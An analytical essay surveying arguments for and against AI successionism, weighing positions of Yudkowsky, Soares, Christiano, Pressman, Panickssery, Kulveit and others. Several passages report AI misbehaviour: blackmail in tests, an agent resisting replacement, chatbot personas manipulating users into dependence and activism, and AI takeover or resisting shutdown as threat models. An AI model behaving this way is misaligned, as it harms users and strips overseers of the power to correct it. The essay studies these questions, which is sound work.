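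Describing how pleasant better values are would not persuade such a mind to adopt them either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and would not want to change back. But it can also predict that there would be fewer cubes, so it declines. For the same reason, most people would refuse a pill that made them obsessed with cubes, even if they knew they would be glad afterwards to have taken it. A superintelligence would understand human pain very well, but that would not give it empathy, since a skilled torturer understands pain too.

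In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares applies this to the wish for all kinds of minds to flourish. A person may think fondly of an ant queen and hope she gets what she wants, but this does not make her think fondly of us. Soares wants AI to share the successionists' own hope that alien minds will get to enjoy alien things. He thinks they take for granted that it will. He says they often misunderstand him as wanting AI to share some narrow human taste, such as liking vanilla ice cream.

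These examples establish that a superintelligence could lack our values, but not that one trained on an enormous amount of human writing would lack them. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did. One commenter on Soares's post accepted that cosmopolitan values probably do not arise automatically but thought they might be quite easy to produce. Most of the best replies to Yudkowsky are about how hard it would be to produce them in an AI.

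### Could AIs care a little?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed with Soares's title but disputed that AIs would care so little about humans that they would kill everyone. He pointed out that humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. Since the only highly intelligent species we know of has this trait, he argued, we should not be nearly certain that AIs will lack it. Even a tiny amount might be enough, because an AI could leave humanity alone with a trillionth of the universe's resources and lose almost nothing. Christiano disputed the prediction that everyone would die, but not the claim that this would be monstrous. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people and that society should try hard to avoid one.

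Soares doubted that human kindness works that way. If five dollars could satisfy the wishes of all fish, he might spend it on that, but he would rather spend it helping them grow into beings that understood friendship. An AI with a similar attitude might "improve" humans into something we would consider as bad as death. Christiano thought most people would ask the creatures first and leave them alone if they did not want to be changed. Another commenter worried that an AI with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of cruelty, and said they might rather be killed than find out.

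Christiano also thought Soares had misunderstood Hanson and Sutton. On Christiano's reading, they think humans should not make enormous sacrifices, or keep AIs as slaves forever, just to ensure that human values prevail. Our ancestors' values gave way to ours, and we are glad they did. People with this view can agree that a universe of identical paperclips would be worthless, but they think AIs are very unlikely to make one. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a LessWrong post about successionism, described an alternative in which every human is replaced with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. That would be successionism without any AI pursuing a single goal without limit, but it would still require getting rid of every human, so it doesn't answer the objection to killing people.

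### *Varieties of Doom*

John David Pressman, who posts on LessWrong as jdp, gives a more detailed case for optimism in *Varieties of Doom* (2025). He starts from an interview in which Yudkowsky told Faggella, the advocate of a worthy successor, that a good future would contain "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". Pressman thinks nearly everyone in the debate wants roughly this, including e/acc followers. He then asks how likely AI successors are to fit the description.

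| Would AI successors... | Pressman's estimate | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| be conscious? | 80% | Language models show self-awareness, though whether they feel anything is unclear |
| exist as separate minds? | 90% | Few people expect one giant AI, and distances between stars would split it up |
| care about one another? | 99% | Beings who like having fun would want to have it together |
| get bored? | 90% | Working agents need something to stop them repeating themselves |
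| avoid tampering with their own rewards? | 80% | Developers meet this problem early and cannot build useful general agents without solving it |
| keep learning? | 90% | Successful agent designs already do this |

The product of the estimates is 46%. Pressman lowers this to about a third because the list is incomplete. He also gives a 50% chance that successors would have a feeling of free will, but leaves this out because he does not think a good future needs it.

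He challenges the objections about consciousness and about what AIs would want. He agrees that killing humanity would be terrible, and calls doing it on purpose an atrocity. He is optimistic partly because different AI models tend to represent the world in similar ways when they learn from data about it. This makes him doubt that AIs will be as alien as Yudkowsky once suggested, although he admits that two minds can understand the world alike and want different things.

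Pressman's estimate for boredom looks too high. The cheesecake eater has a mechanism that stops it from getting stuck, and it still ends up eating one cake forever. Pressman notes that some kinds of boredom would not be valuable, but he allows only 10% for this and every other way of falling short.

Multiplying also assumes that the six qualities are independent, which they probably aren't, since Pressman himself derives caring from fun. Depending on how they are related, his estimates allow anything from a 29% to an 80% chance of getting all six. His larger mistake is to multiply the chances of *lacking* each quality, get 0.4 in a million and conclude that the chance of a paperclip future is negligible. That is the chance of losing all six. Yudkowsky argues that losing one may be enough, and on Pressman's figures the chance of losing at least one is 54%, so a reader who accepts both the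 argument and the figures should be quite worried.

Pressman uses his estimates to decide whether to take the risk at all, and imagines two buttons. The first pauses AI for 30 years, during which he sees a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills most people and permanently ends industrial civilisation. The second continues AI development, with a 10% chance that AIs kill everyone and then settle the universe, creating a future 70% as valuable as ours would have been. He would press the second button, unless the AIs would fill the universe with something as worthless as paperclips.

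If a future in which humans settle the universe counts as 1 and one in which nobody does counts as roughly 0, the pause is worth 0.85 and continuing is worth 0.97. But continuing would be worth 0.90 even if the successors were worthless, so Pressman's exception for paperclips does not follow from these numbers. They favour continuing mainly because he thinks nuclear war during a pause is more likely than extinction by AI. With his one-in-three chance of good successors, the pause becomes the better choice once the risk from AI passes about 20%. If good successors were certain, it would become better at 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk far above either figure, so Pressman could convince them about the successors and still not change their minds about pausing. (The sum also ignores any danger from AI that remains after the pause, which would help Pressman's side.)

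### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Pressman tries to estimate what AIs will value, whereas Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares have no testable theory about it. The three dispute the premise that AIs built with current methods will have alien values. The predictions of extinction and of a barren universe both depend on this premise. The three do not discuss whether AIs would be conscious, and they do not defend killing anyone.

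Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this is the wrong comparison, because evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain learns, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think AI training is more like raising a child. Someone raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

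Barnett and colleagues also reject Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence for alien drives, which includes Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in tests and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They reply that blackmail and antisemitism are human vices, and that most chatbots rarely show them. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could likewise be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

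The cookie comparison leaves out training. If the colleague's employer had dismissed every previous candidate who failed to bring cookies, the cookies would be much weaker evidence of kindness. The essay also calls the theory untestable, even though it counts millions of harmless conversations as evidence against it. A better test would be how AIs behave in situations where seeming friendly was not rewarded in training. If they behaved decently there too, and continued to as they became more capable, Yudkowsky's view should lose credibility.

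Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. Yudkowsky can agree, since he does not insist on biology, but he would deny that current methods produce such AIs. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a human who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster, probably for selfish reasons. Similarly, showing that Grok's antisemitism is human does not make it safe to give Grok more power.

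### Humanity's long record

*A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* (2025), by the LessWrong user freddie-1, argues against replacement without predicting that AIs would have bad values. Its title refers to one of two characters in a comment on Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist*. Mundane Mandy wants her friends and family to live good lives in their biological bodies. Galaxy-brain Gavin cares about the far future and does not mind what its inhabitants are made of. Mandy obviously opposes replacement, and freddie-1 thinks Gavin should too.

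The argument uses the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the longer some things have lasted, the longer we should expect them to continue. A play that theatres have staged for 400 years will probably outlast one that opened last week. Humans come from billions of years of evolution, while AI is new and owes most of its improvement to humans. If Gavin wants intelligence to flourish for as long as possible, humanity looks like the safer choice.

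In case Gavin replies that a superintelligence could work out how to survive, freddie-1 imagines "Ants 2.0", ants with the intelligence of pigeons but no instinct to dig nests, leave scent trails, sting predators or look after their young. If they replaced ordinary ants, they would soon die out, because a pigeon's intelligence is not enough to reinvent what ants do without thinking. freddie-1 suggests that AIs might likewise lack something evolution gave us, such as a good rate of change between generations. An AI too cautious about modifying itself could stagnate forever, and one too eager could decay.

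The Lindy effect gives different answers depending on what one measures. Life on Earth is about four billion years old, but our species is only about 300,000, industrial civilisation is only a few centuries old, and most species that ever lived are extinct. If humans can count the survival record of the microbes they descend from as their own, AIs that learned from humans might be able to count part of it too. Ants are also a poor model for a superintelligence, which could learn about nests without having an instinct for building them. freddie-1's argument here depends on the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about curiosity, since they expect an AI to do by calculation whatever our instincts do, and to do it better. The self-modification example holds up better against this objection, because an AI might see that it was stagnating and not mind.

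One reader objected that AIs could rule and still keep humans alive to help them out of any rut. Gavin would then have a reason to preserve humanity but not to leave it in charge. In reply, freddie-1 said that the rut might lie in the AI's own values, and that humans could then correct it only if they had the power to overrule the AI, citing an Anthropic experiment in which an AI agent resisted replacement by a more capable model even after learning that the new model had the same goals.

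## Is a preference for humanity legitimate, and who may decide to replace it?

Nina Panickssery would reject replacing humanity even with an AI wiser, kinder and happier than humans. She admits that an impartial theory, one that adds up what is good for everyone, could hardly insist on biological humans. Successionists often raise this against her, but she thinks it is irrelevant because she doesn't rely on such a theory. She wants humanity to continue because it is her own kind.

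### Family and species

Panickssery compares humanity to a family. She prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and would not kill or sterilise them so that smarter, kinder, happier people could take their place. In her view, successionists ask everyone to accept the same replacement for all of humanity and be pleased about it.

She expects other people to agree that everyone may prefer their own family, without asking them to prefer hers. She also expects them to agree that they too would like the species to survive. People can then defend humanity together without first proving that humans are worth more than AIs.

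The family comparison also limits what she can claim. A mother may spend her savings on her son rather than on a needier stranger, but she may not take the stranger's kidney for him. Likewise, a preference for humans can justify not building a successor, but it is a much weaker justification for mistreating AIs that already exist.

One commenter used a similar distinction to answer the charge of speciesism, arguing that AIs that don't exist have no wish to exist, so nobody wrongs them by not building them. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is strong reason not to create a miserable being but no matching reason to create a happy one. The commenter compared the preferences of merely possible beings to hypothetical votes, which nobody counts in an election. Another commenter was unconvinced because they were very glad to exist and expected similar beings to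 be just as glad. Even if the asymmetry holds, it no longer supports the first commenter's answer once the AIs are running and have preferences of their own.

### Llamas and a fast simulation

Panickssery accepts very gradual improvement of humanity if each generation endorses the next and nobody is replaced at any particular moment. She thinks our evolution from chimps was like this (strictly, humans and chimps share an ancestor). She contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

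Some people told her that if she accepts slow evolution, she should also accept a very fast, accurate simulation of it. A computer would run copies of her and her family, let their descendants evolve, and send the result out to repopulate the world. She agreed that this might be fine if the simulation had no bugs, the copies really were her family, and everyone along the way lived a full life that felt as long as ours. No generation could be skipped, because she values her children for themselves and not for the grandchildren they might produce. She is less sure about editing herself, one gene at a time, into her own distant descendant, but might accept that too if she could reflect on each step.

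Panickssery doesn't object to speed or to strange descendants, and by "my own kind" she seems to mean an unbroken line of people more than a type of body. A commenter replied that anyone who is happy for their grandchildren to replace them is already a kind of successionist, and that "we're merely talking price". Another mocked this, saying the same complaint applies to anyone who likes good things but can't define "good". The mockery is fair, since a vague boundary can still separate grandchildren from llamas. But the first commenter also asked about adopting a genetically distant child, or a sociable and highly intelligent alien. Parents can wholeheartedly accept a child who isn't descended from them, and Panickssery's account doesn't settle whether an AI could be such a child.

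It is also unclear whether the endorsement must come before or after the change. One commenter changed so much between 2010 and 2025 that their younger self was horrified and resisted for months, but their older self fully approves. If approval afterwards were enough, Yudkowsky and Soares's pill that makes people obsessed with titanium cubes would pass the test, because everyone who took it would be glad. If approval has to come beforehand, much of ordinary growing up fails the test, and so does human evolution, since our ape ancestors never agreed to it.

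### Should people resist the preference?

Panickssery calls her preference for humanity hardwired. One commenter answered that they have a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose them, and work hard to suppress it. Another commenter objected that aggression undermines our other goals today, whereas people can prefer humans without giving up anything else they want. The first commenter disagreed, because they also want happiness and variety in every kind of mind, and a world that excluded conscious AIs would have less of both.

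The commenter is right that a biological origin does not justify a preference. But Panickssery can drop the appeal to biology and keep the preference if she still endorses it on reflection. Another commenter defended her by arguing that a final goal, something wanted for its own sake, needs no justification.

People who lack the preference can use the same defence. One of L Rudolf L's readers felt no more attachment to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and did not think of either as "us". When asked whether they would toss a coin between having a baby and having a robot, the reader said they didn't plan to have children and that existing robots were neither better than babies nor conscious. Panickssery has no argument that would change this reader's mind, and can only point out that most people probably agree with her.

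Most people might not always do so. One of her commenters thought we could create beings who evoke more love than humans do because they deserve more of it. Another of L Rudolf L's readers imagined someone decades from now who finds "Claude 17" so compassionate and poetic that they choose it as their descendant instead of having children. This is a stronger case for succession than any formula about cosmic value, because it depends on ordinary affection. But that person is choosing only their own heir, and loving an AI more than any child they might have had doesn't give them the right to decide that their neighbours should have no children.

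### Plastic forests

L Rudolf L's 2026 series defends attachment to particular things with a parable about a forest. A stranger tells someone walking in the woods that plastic plants and drones could provide more greenery and birds. The walker prefers real plants because they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. The stranger offers to build more of all that too, and accuses the walker of depriving future generations of "infinitely plantier plants". L Rudolf L argues that nobody can list everything they value about a forest, and that doing so for love or happiness would be harder still. If an AI maximised whatever was on the list, it could destroy whatever the list left out.

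People who try to replace the list with one scientific quantity do even worse. Suppose someone values only complexity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. A million zeros have very little, because a one-line program can print them. A million letters of a novel have more, but a program can still use the patterns in English to shorten the text. A million random letters have the most. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Someone who maximised complexity would therefore fill the universe with random noise.

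Entropy is no better as something to maximize. It measures how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside. With 100 gas molecules in a box, there is one way to have them all in the left half, but about 10²⁹ ways to have fifty on each side. Maximizing entropy would spread everything out into thin, uniform gas, while maximizing its opposite, negentropy, would leave everything motionless at absolute zero. L Rudolf L suspects that "intelligence" avoids the same objection only because nobody can define it precisely enough to find its absurd maximum.

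These examples are convincing against anyone who wants to maximise a single measure. But maximising human happiness could go wrong in the same way, so the examples don't favour humans. They also don't count against a successionist who wants AIs to have varied lives with many different goods. One reader defended "potentia", Faggella's word for what ought to grow, as the growing complexity of life in a form that respects individual people. That is much more appealing than gas, but if the goal includes respect for individual people, it's hard to see why they should be replaced.

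Another reader thought L Rudolf L had not tried hard enough to imagine a better forest. The reader described one with climbable trees the size of redwoods, walkways between them, peaches, walnuts, glowing mushrooms, no ticks or mosquitoes, and bears that never attacked anyone. American forests are already much poorer than they were, the reader added, since loggers have cut 96% of the old-growth redwoods. The reader would be glad to see the new forest replace many poorer ones, though not all of them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks forests cannot improve, but it is a weaker argument for replacing people, because the reader judges the new forest by what visitors would enjoy, and trees, unlike humans, have no opinion about being replaced.

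### The right to hold one's ground

L Rudolf L thinks people need a certain territoriality. They may protect themselves, keep their share of the universe and have goals without justifying them in objective terms, even if someone has "proved" that another arrangement would be better.

The reader who brought up the better forest objected that AI companies could claim the same right. If L Rudolf L proved that humans should stay in power, a founder could refuse to listen and defend the company's business model, and an AI could take the whole universe because it wanted to.

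The part about an AI taking everything seems wrong, because a right to keep one's own house doesn't include a right to take the neighbours' houses. But an AI with interests of its own could claim the right in self-defence, for example against people who wanted to switch it off. The reader also pointed out that AIs could come to own nearly everything without violating anyone's property rights. If a town's residents sell their houses one at a time to buyers who can always pay more, each sale may be voluntary, but after thirty years none of the original families live there. Territoriality gives each family a reason to refuse to sell, but it doesn't help the last family keep a school open, so people in that position need some way of deciding together.

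### Dividing the universe

Deciding together is hard when people want different futures. One commenter guessed that no outcome would be desirable to more than half the population. Another replied that most people very probably don't want AI to replace humanity in the foreseeable future. Both could be right, since a majority can reject one future without agreeing on another.

In a comment on Panickssery's post, Cleo Nardo invented the characters Mundane Mandy, who cares about her friends and family, and Galaxy-brain Gavin, who thinks on a cosmic scale. Nardo suggested dividing the universe between them. Mandy would get everything within a billion light years, and Gavin would get everything from there out to 45 billion.

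Mandy's part contains millions of galaxies, but volume grows with the cube of distance, so Gavin would get more than 99.99% of the total. Another commenter thought the limit of what we can reach was nearer 10 billion light years, which would still leave him 99.9%. They also asked whether Mandy cares about anything outside the solar system. If she doesn't, Gavin loses almost nothing by leaving her alone, and a successionist who wants as many good lives as possible has little reason to want humans gone instead of merely outnumbered.

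The division has two problems. First, as someone pointed out, Mandy doesn't want to risk everything she cares about for a small chance of Gavin's utopia, and that risk comes before there is anything to divide. Second, she could not stop Gavin's AIs if they went wrong or later decided that they wanted her galaxies too.

Some people also care about what happens in other people's territory. One commenter argued that some people want to destroy ecosystems to spare wild animals from suffering, others want to protect those ecosystems, and neither side would accept a few galaxies as compensation. A strict religious community might want to raise its children so that none could leave the faith, while outsiders might care about those children. In the commenter's view, filling one part of the universe with vegans doesn't make up for factory farms in another.

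### Letting AIs decide

The strongest case for giving AIs power includes a similar division. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a philosophy blogger and then a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Humans could keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs that think carefully about ethics would decide what to do with the rest. Nobody has to die, so this is control successionism, not the kind Critch described.

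The essay's main reason is that people make terrible moral mistakes. Almost every past society practised some cruelty that we now condemn, and future humans might neglect vast numbers of conscious digital minds. Developers could make AIs more virtuous, smarter and faster than people. Some worry that handing power to AIs would disenfranchise humans. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to representatives, and that few people object to keeping children from voting. The essay cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. If AIs would treat those minds better, billions would benefit for every human who lost a say.

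But voters can remove their representatives, and children grow up and vote, whereas humans could probably never take power back from much more capable AIs. And if the right to decide depends on numbers, whoever creates the most minds chooses the electorate. The quadrillion minds don't exist yet, so people would still have to decide whether to create them before those minds could vote.

Bentham's Bulldog also expects humans to reject some correct moral advice. Suppose careful reasoning showed that the best future held an enormous number of people whose lives were barely worth living, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog predicts that humans in charge would probably refuse to create that future, and counts this as a reason to hand over power. But people would then be giving AIs authority over questions on which they would reject the AIs' answers. They might do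 so knowingly, as parents accept that their children will disagree with them, but a vote would not count as informed consent if nobody had mentioned the likely disagreements.

### Kulveit's arguments about legitimacy

In an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that replacement would be illegitimate because most humans want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring it about are force and trickery. He cites no poll, but the claim about what most humans want hardly needs one. An impartial reader should accept the argument against any replacement imposed on people, since killing or deceiving billions of them is terrible on almost any moral theory.

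It doesn't rule out a succession that people choose freely. One of Panickssery's commenters could imagine endorsing a future in which people mostly stopped reproducing biologically, lived almost forever and gradually changed until they were no longer human. Even then, a majority vote might not be fair to everyone. Someone suggested that most people, after reflection, might come to regard having an unenhanced child as child abuse, and thought Panickssery's worry about this was reasonable. Someone else agreed that even an aligned AI could be a serious threat to people with unusual values. A fairer rule would let people leave humanity without making anyone follow them, though those who stayed would need enough power to protect themselves.

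Kulveit also says that people alive today have no right to make an extinction-level decision for all potential future humans, or to betray the generations who suffered and sacrificed to get us here. These arguments are less convincing. Potential humans don't exist any more than potential AIs do, so it's inconsistent to count the humans but ignore the AIs because they don't exist. Our ancestors would also have objected to many changes we're glad of, including some of the moral progress Kulveit presumably wants to keep.

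His argument from moral uncertainty is better. Nobody fully understands consciousness, meaning or value, so replacing humanity could irreversibly destroy something important before anyone knew what it was. Suppose a future with humans is worth 1, and an AI successor has an 80% chance of being worth 2 and a 20% chance of being worth nothing. Replacing humanity now has an expected value of 1.6, which is better than keeping humans. But if people could wait, find out which kind of successor they had and replace humanity only with the good kind, the expected value would be 1.8. A purely impartial reader should then wait, even if they think replacement would probably be an improvement.

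This works only if waiting is informative and fairly safe. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing everything in the meantime passes about 11%. Pressman's estimate of a 15% chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war during a 30-year pause would therefore be enough to make waiting the worse choice. Lost time matters much less. One of Panickssery's commenters estimated that each year of delay puts about one more galaxy out of reach, so even a thousand years would lose only a tiny fraction of the billions available.

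### Persuasion and moral insight

People might try to find out whether a successor was good by asking it, but Kulveit warns against confusing an AI's skill at persuasion with moral progress. Some personas of OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o persuaded users to give them resources, become emotionally dependent on them and campaign for AI rights, yet few people would want that model to run the future. Kulveit reminds anyone who thinks those users were fools that AIs will only get better at manipulation.

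This should worry an impartial reader at least as much as it should worry Panickssery, because someone who would hand over the future for a good enough argument needs to know which arguments are good. Bentham's Bulldog proposes asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, and testing the AIs on philosophy benchmarks. If the AIs passed, people could ask them whether objective moral truths exist. But a survey of philosophers would partly measure how convincing they found the AIs, and a convincing argument may still be a bad one. The essay's other conditions are safer. They are strong evidence that AIs are not secretly scheming, such as good behaviour when they have the option to misbehave, and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

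The same worry applies to the person who might one day prefer Claude 17 to having children. A reader of L Rudolf L asked why anyone who expects to hold that view correctly in fifty years shouldn't adopt it today. But feeling sure of the view wouldn't show that it was correct, because someone Claude 17 had manipulated could feel as sure as someone who had learned something about it.

### From "someday" to "soon"

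Kulveit's last important charge is that successionists often use a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one. The bold claim is that the kinds of succession we are likely to get if we do nothing to prevent them are good. The modest one is that some form of succession might happen and might even be desirable. A person can accept the modest claim and still think that AI companies racing one another would produce a terrible successor. Seeing the difference between the two claims doesn't require a preference for humans, so an impartial reader should fully accept this criticism.

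It applies only to people who make that leap, and Bentham's Bulldog does not. Bentham's Bulldog says explicitly that the essay is mainly about whether to hand over power, not when, and warns that AIs built only to maximise profit could end up with most of the world's resources. But Bentham's Bulldog is wary of short-term efforts to prevent a handover, because they make it less likely that one ever happens. Kulveit would rather take that risk, because he thinks humans could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and should do so before they consider handing anything over.

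Critics of successionism can make the reverse mistake if they show that every successor likely to arrive soon would be bad and then conclude that none could ever be good. L Rudolf L's reader, who gave the example of the better forest, thought it illegitimate to rule out every form of succession now. Kulveit avoids the mistake by allowing that a wiser humanity might choose a handover after reflection, but he doesn't explain how people would know when they had become wise enough.
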